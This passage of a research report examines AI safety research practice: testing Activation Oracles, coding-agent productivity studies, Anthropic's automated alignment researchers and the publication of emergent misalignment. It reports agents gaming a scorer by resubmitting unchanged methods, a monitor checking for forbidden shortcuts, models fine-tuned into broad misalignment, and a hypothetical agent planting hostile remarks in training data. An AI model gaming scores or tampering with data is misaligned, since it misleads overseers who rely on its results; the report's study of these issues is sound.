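Later fellows did much of the checking of Activation Oracles. Karvonen's group had warned in the forum post *Activation Oracles* that an oracle might make up plausible guesses. Three months later, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reported tests from the next MATS cohort. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the team pressed for details, the answers were confident but made up. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles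 Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that many apparent successes could be explained by an oracle reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and answering from that, without detecting anything the model had not stated.

Bauer and De Schamphelaere, from the next cohort, found that one of the criticisms was partly a problem of measurement. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But when they compared an example where "Yes" was correct with one where "No" was correct, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability on the first 83% of the time. Their own tests have weaknesses too, because they use language models to grade many of the oracle's answers and found the grades unreliable, especially for vagueness.

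## Do AI coding agents help small teams more than large ones?

Coding agents let a small team do more with the people it has. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. They have improved a lot since the discovery of emergent misalignment in late 2024. According to the forum post *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks they went from "basically didn't work" to "basically works" in December 2025, though they still need a person's direction and judgement.

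### What agents do in a safety project

If a team ran the insecure-code experiment today, an agent could filter the coding examples, rewrite the requests for each control, start the 28 training jobs, send the test questions, have another model score the answers and plot the results. People would still have to decide that a low self-rating was worth investigating, and think of controls they could use to distinguish a malicious model from a damaged one.

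Agents are especially useful for quick first tests. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, used to put together a clumsy test himself or ask a student to run a short experiment. Now he gives the question to Claude Code and gets a first answer after "a few days of GPU time", without taking up anyone else's time.

Coding agents change which skills are scarce. In Hughes and Perez's *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Perez puts 70% of the weight on "getting ideas to work quickly" when he describes what makes a strong collaborator. A newcomer with an agent can now do much of that without years of programming. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises people with 30 hours for a project to leave all the coding to agents. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog reports that Neel Nanda thinks his MATS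 fellows already go "way faster" with AI help, but this is second-hand and unquantified.

How much agents help depends on the kind of research. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher calls the previous six months a "step-change" in the usefulness of agents, but expects them to help more with experiments than with conceptual work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* similarly argues that agents can take over much of the technical work on tests and monitoring well before they can help much with working out which threats matter.

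Agents can be slow even at routine experiments. Goodfire's *You and your research agent* describes agents that run a whole script at a time. If the script loads a large model, runs for several minutes and then fails on a trivial error, the agent has to load the model again. A person working in a notebook, where the model stays in memory, can fix one line and continue.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

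If coding takes up a fraction f of a project and agents make it s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is 40% of the work and agents make it five times faster, the project takes 60% + 8% = 68% of the original time, which makes it about 1.5 times faster overall.

| Coding's share of the project | Coding 2× faster | Coding 5× faster | Coding takes no time |
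|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 40% | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 60% | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 2.8× | 5× |

The share of time spent on coding changes over a project. In the earlier example, a three-week pilot is followed by 14 weeks of controls and writing. If coding takes up two weeks of the pilot and five of the remaining 14, making it five times faster shortens the pilot to 1.4 weeks and the rest to 10. That cuts the time to first result by more than half, but the time to publication by less than a third.

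Shorter pilots also reduce the time lost to failures. At a 30% success rate, the average wait for a successful pilot drops from 10 weeks to under five. A team that needs several attempts to find something worth publishing therefore gains by more than the factor of 1.5.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a more generous formula to estimate what agents have done for researchers at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before, and code output rises by a factor M while their other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

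M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, that is about 2.8. For the project with 40% coding and a fivefold increase, the same formula gives 1.9, while the first formula gives 1.5. The first formula assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. Kwa's assumes that faster coding can make up for some of the other work, for example when a researcher runs five variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The first probably fits a particular paper better, and Kwa's may fit a year's research.

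Kwa acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of research. Agents may write longer programs for the same purpose, and they tempt people into writing programs nobody needs. One of his examples from METR is a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. A rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment is that AI makes code 1.83 times longer. With that figure, his more detailed model gives a gain of around two, while his central guess is 2.5. Others at METR disagree with him. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

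### METR's attempts to measure the gain

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI makes programmers faster by studying 16 developers working on projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

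Those results are out of date because the tools were far weaker then. METR (2026) ran a follow-up study starting in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect.

The second experiment also ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them by hand. One said he left out tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 without. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task took. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models bring "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

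METR's other methods give larger estimates but are less reliable. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff. A language model estimated that the tasks would have taken roughly 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. The sessions cover only tasks that people chose to give an agent, so the gain across a whole week's work is probably much smaller.

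METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, and asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, as well as how much faster. The two can differ because someone may use AI to quickly build a dashboard that they would never have spent two days on without it. METR's *Featured Research* gives the typical answer for value as 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents may be no better at judging this than the developers in 2025 who thought they were faster when they were slower.

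### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for more than two years. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged.

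By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months. Their cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew over the following months.

The researchers checked whether developers were just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. However, with two stricter statistical methods, the average effect of adopting AI was only 14 to 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods underestimate a gain that builds up with use.

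Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This may favour small safety teams, which often write new code for each experiment, over lab researchers who work within a large existing system. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain. In METR's second experiment, the new recruits, some of whom had smaller and younger projects, gained less than the returning developers.

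### Agents that finished the engineering but not the research

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce better research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One, partly from UK AISI, was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on.

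Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for API use and access to GPUs. It could search the web, rent computing power, run experiments and send drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The people running the study only fixed a bug in the agent software, gave both agents an extra day and asked for clearer writing. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

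Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, then dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half their API budget. When AI reviewers objected to the basic design, the agents usually added caveats instead of starting again.

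The persona paper had one result that might interest people who study emergent misalignment. When the agent fine-tuned a model only on the style of misaligned answers, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. A researcher who noticed this early might have built a better paper around it.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models, which may do better. For now, the experiment suggests that an agent can save a small team an engineer's time but can't replace its lead.

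### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents do much better when they can use a test to check whether they are succeeding. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system of agents that look for ways to train known faults out of a model. The ten faults included deception, flattery of the user and giving in to jailbreaks. The project came partly from a very small team inside a lab, since two of the three authors were at Anthropic, one as a fellow.

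For each fault, the system works as follows:

1. Four agents write a survey of the existing research.
2. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
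5. A separate program scores the model, and the agents share the result before trying again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the original model scores 0.6 and the trained one scores 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The system combines results from several tests using the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method can't score well by improving on just one. It also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

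For all ten faults, the agents' best method outperformed the original model on a further test that the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest would be about eight points too high. The 28 researchers also may not be the strongest in the field.

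In another test, agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents also tended to settle on the standard approach. For flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of the same one.

The agents also need someone to identify the fault and build a test for it first. Nobody had a benchmark for emergent misalignment in November 2024, so a system like this would have had nothing to improve. It could now be very useful for finding ways to prevent the effect.

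### What labs can do with more agents

A small team can afford to run this system, and its code is public. Chen and colleagues put the cost of each agent at about $4 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, and five GPUs at the $3 an hour assumed earlier would add $720. The total of $1,680 is about the same as the cost of training the 28 GPT-4o models in the emergent misalignment comparison, although it leaves out the literature survey and the scoring.

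Labs can run many more agents at once. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents at API prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At $4 an hour per agent, $7,000 a day would keep about 73 agents running around the clock. At $600 a day each, a team of three would spend $432,000 over 240 working days, about a quarter of the largest recorded figure for Truthful AI's main grant. The developers He and colleagues studied spent far less, averaging $856 each on Claude Code in April 2026. At that rate, three people would spend about $31,000 a year.

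Labs also get the best models first. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Claude Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, before its release in February 2026. Labs can also use agents on models that outsiders can't access. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

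Small teams have some advantages of their own. An agent can supply a skill that a group of three lacks and that a lab already has on staff, such as repairing GPU servers. It also adds labour without adding another colleague to consult. And small teams often choose experiments that need little computing, so they lose less time waiting for it. Kwa cites a rough rule in which a lab's overall progress depends on both labour and computing:

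progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Under that rule, making a lab's researchers 2.8 times more productive speeds up its progress only 1.77 times if computing stays the same. A team whose experiment costs $60 would keep more of the gain. Some work inside labs also needs management to approve the use of scarce computing for training, as *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* points out, and agents can't speed up that approval.

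No study directly compares how much coding agents help small and large teams. Small teams probably gain proportionally more on cheap experiments that start from new code. Large labs should gain more wherever they can score results automatically and try thousands of variations, and that advantage will grow if agents get better at judging open-ended work.

### Can anyone check all of it?

The software company struggled to review its pull requests. Their number tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

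AI developers show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes that did. It fell below 30% among "fleet operators", whose work appears to be the most automated. Their rate was already only about half in early 2024, so part of the gap reflects who is in this group.

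How much harm this does is less clear. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI, in which bugs per developer and incidents per change grew several times faster than output.

Mistakes in research code can be harder to notice because there are no customers to report them. Suppose an agent prepares 6,000 examples of insecure code and leaves a hostile remark in 1% of them. The model trained on them might turn hostile while the control trained on secure code stays normal, and the team would blame the security flaws. Reading every example for ten seconds would take almost 17 hours. A random sample of 300 would take 50 minutes and have a 95% chance of including at least one hostile remark.

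The lead of a small team may not have time to check all the results that agents help produce. A lead who spends one day a week meeting with eight fellows would need three days if agents tripled each fellow's results and each result took as much discussion as before. Without that time, the lead can review fewer results closely or all of them superficially, and either way the group publishes less than its experiments would allow.

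AI reviewers can take over some of the checking. Members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, quoted by Willison in October 2026, say Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before a person looks at them. It catches most routine mistakes. Judging research is harder. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many small ones. Since both papers were bad, the test couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

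Agents can also cheat, though Chen and colleagues caught it in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even honest agents may repeat the same mistake on questions whose answers are hard to check, and that neither people nor other agents may notice. A lab could then believe it had made a model safe when it hadn't. Hiring more reviewers would help only if at least one of them could recognise the mistake.

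## What does fast informal publication add, and what does it cost?

A small team that can't check everything itself can publish early and let other researchers look for mistakes. In AI safety this usually means a thread on X, a forum post or a preprint, months before a journal publishes the work. Readers get the result sooner, but much of the checking happens after people have started to repeat the claim.

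### From an X thread to a journal

An X thread is the quickest way to share a result. The researcher writes a few short posts, adds a chart and needs nobody's approval. A LessWrong post takes more work because readers expect an explanation of the method. They also often reply at length. The Alignment Forum is more selective. Transformer reports that authors first have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough.

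A preprint is a complete paper. Moderators at arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, check that a paper belongs there but don't review its findings. Conferences and journals send papers to reviewers, which takes longer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Some people would rather not write papers at all. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time for writing.

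Emergent misalignment went through all five channels.

| Channel | Who checks the work first | Date | Weeks after the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| X thread | nobody | February 2025 | 0 |
| Forum post | nobody, or a moderator | February 2025 | 0 |
| Preprint | moderators, for subject and format | by 25 February 2025 | 0 |
| Conference (ICML) | volunteer reviewers | July 2025 | about 20 |
| Journal (*Nature*) | referees and an editor | 14 January 2026 | 46 |

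Betley and colleagues used the three quickest channels, the thread, the forum post and the preprint, at about the same time. They could have posted the first hostile answers on X about twelve weeks earlier, or more, but they would not yet have had the controls that ruled out a broken model. How much time a thread saves depends mostly on how much checking the team does before posting it.

*Nature* received the manuscript on 18 April 2025, accepted it on 19 November and published it online on 14 January 2026, when the preprint was almost eleven months old. Review and revision took 31 weeks, and production took another eight. Even the conference came late for many readers. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

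### What other researchers did with the preprint

The team released its code and training data, so others could start from a working experiment. It also continued its own experiments, and on 23 April 2025 Evans gave a talk on unpublished results by Betley and colleagues. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that month, gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o. The effect also appeared in base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into assistants, and in early tests of reasoning models. The audience could plan experiments around these findings months before they appeared in *Nature*.

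In June, Turner, Soligo and their co-authors showed that small open models were enough to study the effect. OpenAI released its own follow-up the same month, in which Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers didn't.

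Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. In the original experiment, the model copied thousands of flawed answers written by another model, and it might have picked up malice from details in them. o3-mini got only a score for each of its own answers, which carries much less information, but the effect still appeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may already have some representation of misaligned behaviour, which the training brings out.

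They then looked for that representation inside GPT-4o:

1. They recorded the model's activations on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into about 2.1 million features.
3. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
4. They strengthened or weakened features near the top of the ranking while the model wrote its answers, and measured whether misalignment changed.

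The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona", was tenth in the ranking. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Betley's team had no access to GPT-4o's activations, but the preprint gave people with access a reason to examine them. This is probably the largest benefit of early publication for a very small team, which can find an odd result but doesn't have the staff or access to investigate it fully.

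### Objections from a forum reader

Publishing early also brought criticism. One reader questioned the original result in a reply to Turner and Soligo's forum post. The reader wrote that, on the preregistered questions, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the jailbroken control. The much larger figures came from questions the team had selected, or from prompts that made the model answer in the format of its training data. The reader also saw nothing special about misalignment, arguing that if models generalise every concept they learn, people could just as well talk about "emergent sportiness".

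The first objection is serious, but the two models differ despite their similar rates, because only the jailbroken one readily accepts harmful requests. The *Peer Review File*, which contains the *Nature* referees' reports and the team's replies, also has newer evidence. GPT-4.1, trained on the same insecure code, gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions much more often than GPT-4o had.

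The second objection implies that misalignment, if it spreads like any other concept, should spread less easily from code to conversation than from one kind of advice to another. In OpenAI's experiments, insecure code did cause less misalignment than bad advice. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they made the data, so the question remains open.

Other readers' comments led to quick changes. One reader worried that companies might accidentally collect the harmful examples from the web and train their models on them, so the team compressed the files to make that less likely. Another researcher found that small models trained on bad financial advice often brought up money when answering unrelated questions, and the team added a note to its post.

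### What the *Nature* referees asked for

*Nature* used three referees, one of whom worked jointly with another. Referee 1 liked the paper but wanted a clearer account of what each experiment was meant to test. Referee 2 called the observations original "but of questionable significance" and asked for much more.

| Referee 2's request | The team's response |
|---|---|
| Show the effect in subjects other than code | cited follow-up preprints; the editor agreed that this was enough |
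| Test at lower temperatures (less randomness in the model's choice of words) | ran the test and found the effect at each temperature |
| Add controls to an experiment with number sequences | ran two, and neither produced misalignment |
| Train on harmless code that contains sinister words | declined, because the security-class control already used the same code as the main experiment |
| Test defences | cited follow-up preprints |
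| Rename the effect | declined, but explained the name |

The new controls for the number experiment show what a referee can add. In the original experiment, the team told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. It produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The team then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. The trained model gave misaligned answers, especially when the format of the question resembled the training data. Training on any long list of numbers might have had this effect, so the new controls used sequences from a model with no instruction and from one told to be helpful. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no misalignment in either case.

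Most of the other new material in the *Nature* article didn't come from the referees. Evans had already presented results on GPT-4.1, base models and the course of training in his April talk, five days after *Nature* received the manuscript. To study the course of training, the team tested models every ten steps as they learned to write either secure or insecure code. The two groups began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. Their coding had diverged earlier and kept changing afterwards, so stopping the training early is unlikely to remove the misalignment while keeping the insecure-code skill.

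The review also made the article easier to follow. The team organised it around the explanations it wanted to test, and separated misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, from misalignment, where the model does harm without being asked. This distinction mattered because Referee 2 believed earlier work had already explained the result. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Referee 2 argued that if fine-tuning on bad code weakens that direction, the spread of the damage is unsurprising. The team replied that refusals concern harmful requests, while its model gives harmful answers to innocent ones. The jailbroken control supports this reply, because it had mostly stopped refusing without becoming hostile.

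Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" after the first revision, partly because the team relied on follow-up work that nobody had peer reviewed. Several unreviewed papers can repeat one another's mistakes, and at least one of those the team cited came from Evans's own group. But the others used different models and training data, and OpenAI's researchers applied a stricter scoring method. This follow-up work is better evidence than a referee could get from reading the manuscript, and the team could cite it only because it had published the preprint first.

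The team said the paper had 72 citations after just over seven months, and Referee 1 counted the amount of follow-up work in its favour. This shows that researchers found the result interesting, though some who cited it may disagree with it.

Because of the early release, the name "emergent misalignment" was already hard to change when Referee 2 objected to it. The referee thought "emergent" was hype borrowed from the study of complex systems, and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment". The team first answered that changing the name would be impractical because other papers already used it. If the paper had gone to *Nature* before anyone else saw it, changing the name would have taken almost no effort. The team later added a better argument, that in language-model research an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. This fits insecure code fairly well, since weaker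 models hardly show the effect, but it fits bad advice less well, because bad advice misaligns even very small models.

Publication in *Nature* also reached people who don't read AI forums. Science Media Centre Spain, which collects experts' comments for journalists, published a reaction from Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid who had no part in the work.

### Did a lab take up Activation Oracles in four months?

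Activation Oracles seem to have reached a frontier lab's safety tests even faster. The preprint came out on 17 December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a company's report on its tests of a new model) listed "activation oracles" among the methods it had tried. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, 16 weeks after the preprint, cites the paper. The 2026 observer who praised Evans's research taste concluded that an outside technique might reach the most advanced models within weeks.

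The Mythos card does confirm a link, but a looser one. Anthropic says there that it used to call its own tool an activation oracle and now calls it an "activation verbalizer", because it trains the tool differently. Karvonen's group trained its oracles on questions with known answers. Anthropic's method doesn't need known answers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works as follows:

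1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short description z.
2. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recreate the activation.
3. Training changes both models to reduce the average error, ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt.

The verbalizer does well only if its description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. That formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on ordinary summaries, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

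Anthropic did find uses for it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The descriptions can include false details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur across several tokens.

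However, four people who worked at Anthropic co-wrote both the preprint by Karvonen and colleagues and the verbalizer paper. Much of Anthropic's further work therefore doesn't count towards time to uptake, because the company would have known about the method without a preprint. Collaboration probably did more than fast publication to get the method quickly from Evans's group into the system card.

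Work by researchers who had no part in the original paper is better evidence of what publication did. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported their critical tests about three months after the preprint. By May 2026, Chalnev had independently arrived at a method close to Anthropic's and named it "Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles". They all needed the public paper, and they took it up in three to five months.

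### Who reads the work, and who sees the correction

Forum readers can respond within hours, but many of them share the authors' assumptions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't take part in those conferences. Transformer also cites a group of researchers who fear that studies of scheming AI, most of them written by a small, overlapping set of authors, may repeat the mistakes of research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists' hopes led them to read too much into what they saw.

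Forums seldom supply a reader like Referee 2, who doubted that the result mattered and had to be answered. Sceptical outsiders can be wrong, though, as Referee 2 seems to have been about refusals. The forum reader had also found some of the same weaknesses, including the low rates on the preregistered questions and the doubtful name. The authors could have ignored the forum reader, but an editor at *Nature* was waiting for their answer. Conference review offers less than it used to, because some overworked reviewers now delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. ICML has added a warning about this to its rules.

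Evans thinks that a blog post often lacks the rigour of a good paper. His group has used blogs for research updates, a format that suits results others might want to build on but that don't yet justify months of control experiments. Readers may, however, mistake an update for a finished finding. The risk is greater with a thread, which has little room for the conditions under which a result holds.

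Corrections then have to reach the people who saw the first version. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do, but in the case of emergent misalignment, the lower rate on the preregistered questions never became as well known as the 20% figure. Journal publication doesn't necessarily fix this, since the *Nature* abstract gives an even higher rate, "as many as 50%", which reflects the newer GPT-4.1.

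The security-class control may matter more, because it makes changing the wording look like an easy way to prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues repeat the original finding in *Nature* without the qualification that Evans has since added. A developer who knows only the 2025 preprint or the *Nature* article could change the wording, run the usual test questions and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

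## How much of the record is selection and luck?

Published work is a poor guide to how often small teams succeed, because a team that finds nothing usually has nothing to publish. Emergent misalignment appeared in *Nature*, but three people who spent the same winter on a failed idea may have left no public record.

Much of the discussion is about one successful group, so there is a serious risk of survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the cases that succeeded. To find out whether small teams do better, someone would have to compare the success rates of small and large teams, which requires a count of attempts that nobody has made, although the successes are easy to list.

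### How many small teams are there?

Arb Research sorts the field into about 70 research agendas, meaning sets of papers with similar methods or aims, and estimates how many people work on most of them. For 18 agendas, the estimate is ten full-time equivalents or fewer. Small lines of work are therefore common, but these estimates can't be used to count teams, because several groups can work on one agenda. Emergent misalignment, for example, has 10 to 50 people and 17 papers and posts by several groups. Even an agenda with ten people might be three teams or ten people working alone.

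*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about fifty small organisations, which is closer to what is needed. A few of them, such as the funding agency ARIA, don't run experiments, but the count probably misses many more groups that do. One commenter noticed that the author had revised the staff figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the current staff total might be 50 to 100% too low. The author replied that part of the revision came from a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. If the number of small organisations is also 50 to 100% too low, there are 75 to 100 of them, plus the small teams inside labs.

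### What the lists leave out

Both lists make it easier to find successful groups than unsuccessful ones. Arb Research used only public information and says it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. It searched for papers with terms such as "AI safety" in the title or abstract, and collected every paper by about 120 safety researchers. A paper that used other terms could therefore be included if a well-known researcher wrote it, but might be missed if it came from an unknown group.

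Arb Research's review contains roughly 800 links to papers, posts and other material. At the end, it lists only three organisations with no public technical output that year and two inactive lines of work. Even these aren't clear failures, since an organisation may be working on something it hasn't released.

The *Field Growth Analysis* has a similar gap. It gives a closing date for only three of its nearly 70 technical organisations, and all three had ten or fewer staff. More than forty date from 2022 or later, and only one of those has closed. This is probably because a list compiled in 2025 misses groups that formed and broke up before then, though safety organisations may instead be unusually durable. The author also estimated staff numbers partly from what each organisation had produced, so the staff of a group with no output are easy to undercount.

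Neither list includes abandoned projects, which must be far more common than closed organisations. A team can drop three ideas in a year and still appear as one active group with one good paper.

### A hundred teams with a 3% chance each

If N teams each have a probability p of a major result, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 100 small teams each have an independent 3% chance of producing a famous result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average, three teams will succeed, though any particular team will probably fail.

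Suppose someone interviews the three winners. They describe cheap models, few meetings, an experienced lead and a grant with loose conditions. All of this may be true, but the 97 other teams could give the same description, so the interviews would show only that these conditions are compatible with success, not that they make it more likely.

### Teams of four and teams of 25

Small groups also produce more extreme averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the averages of randomly formed groups of n people have a standard deviation of

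σ/√n

Suppose researchers' work in a given year scores 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that team size doesn't affect anyone's score. The averages for teams of four then have a standard deviation of 20/√4, or 10. For teams of 25, it is 20/√25, or 4.

| | Teams of 4 | Teams of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the team average | 10 | 4 |
| Teams above 110, out of 100 | about 16 | fewer than 1 |
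| Teams below 90, out of 100 | about 16 | fewer than 1 |

In a ranking of all 200 teams, nearly all of the top 16 and nearly all of the bottom 16 would be small. A reader who saw only the top 16 would conclude that small teams are better.

Counting discoveries per person can make a lucky small team look unusually productive. Suppose 100 researchers each have a 3% chance of a major discovery this year. Whether they work in 25 teams of four or four teams of 25, the chance of at least one discovery is 95%, and the expected number is three. But a team of four with one discovery looks about six times as productive per person as a team of 25 with one discovery, and the 22 or so small teams with no discovery are easy to overlook.

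### The small-schools case

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes an expensive mistake of this kind. In the late 1990s, the Gates Foundation began supporting small schools across the United States. By 2001 it had given about $1.7 billion to education projects, and other foundations had joined it in backing small schools. One argument for small schools was that they made up an unusually large share of the best-performing schools.

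Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade scores. If size were unrelated to rank, one or two of the 50 smallest schools should have been in the top 50. Six were, but nine were in the bottom 50. Overall, fifth-grade scores hardly changed with school size.

Small schools appear at both ends of the ranking for the same reason. A few very able children can greatly raise the average of a school with 50 pupils, and a few struggling ones can lower it as much, but they make little difference in a school with 500. Washington Monthly's *Why the Best Performing Schools Are Small Schools* (2013) notes that many charities besides the Gates Foundation had invested in small schools after looking only at the top of the ranking.

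Among eleventh-graders, small schools were again common at both extremes, but larger schools did better on average. Wainer suggests that a large high school can offer more subjects and more specialised teachers. He cites a Seattle-area school with 1,800 students that split into five with help from a Gates grant of almost $1 million. Students complained that they had only one English teacher and one mathematics teacher, and that staff were teaching subjects they didn't really know.

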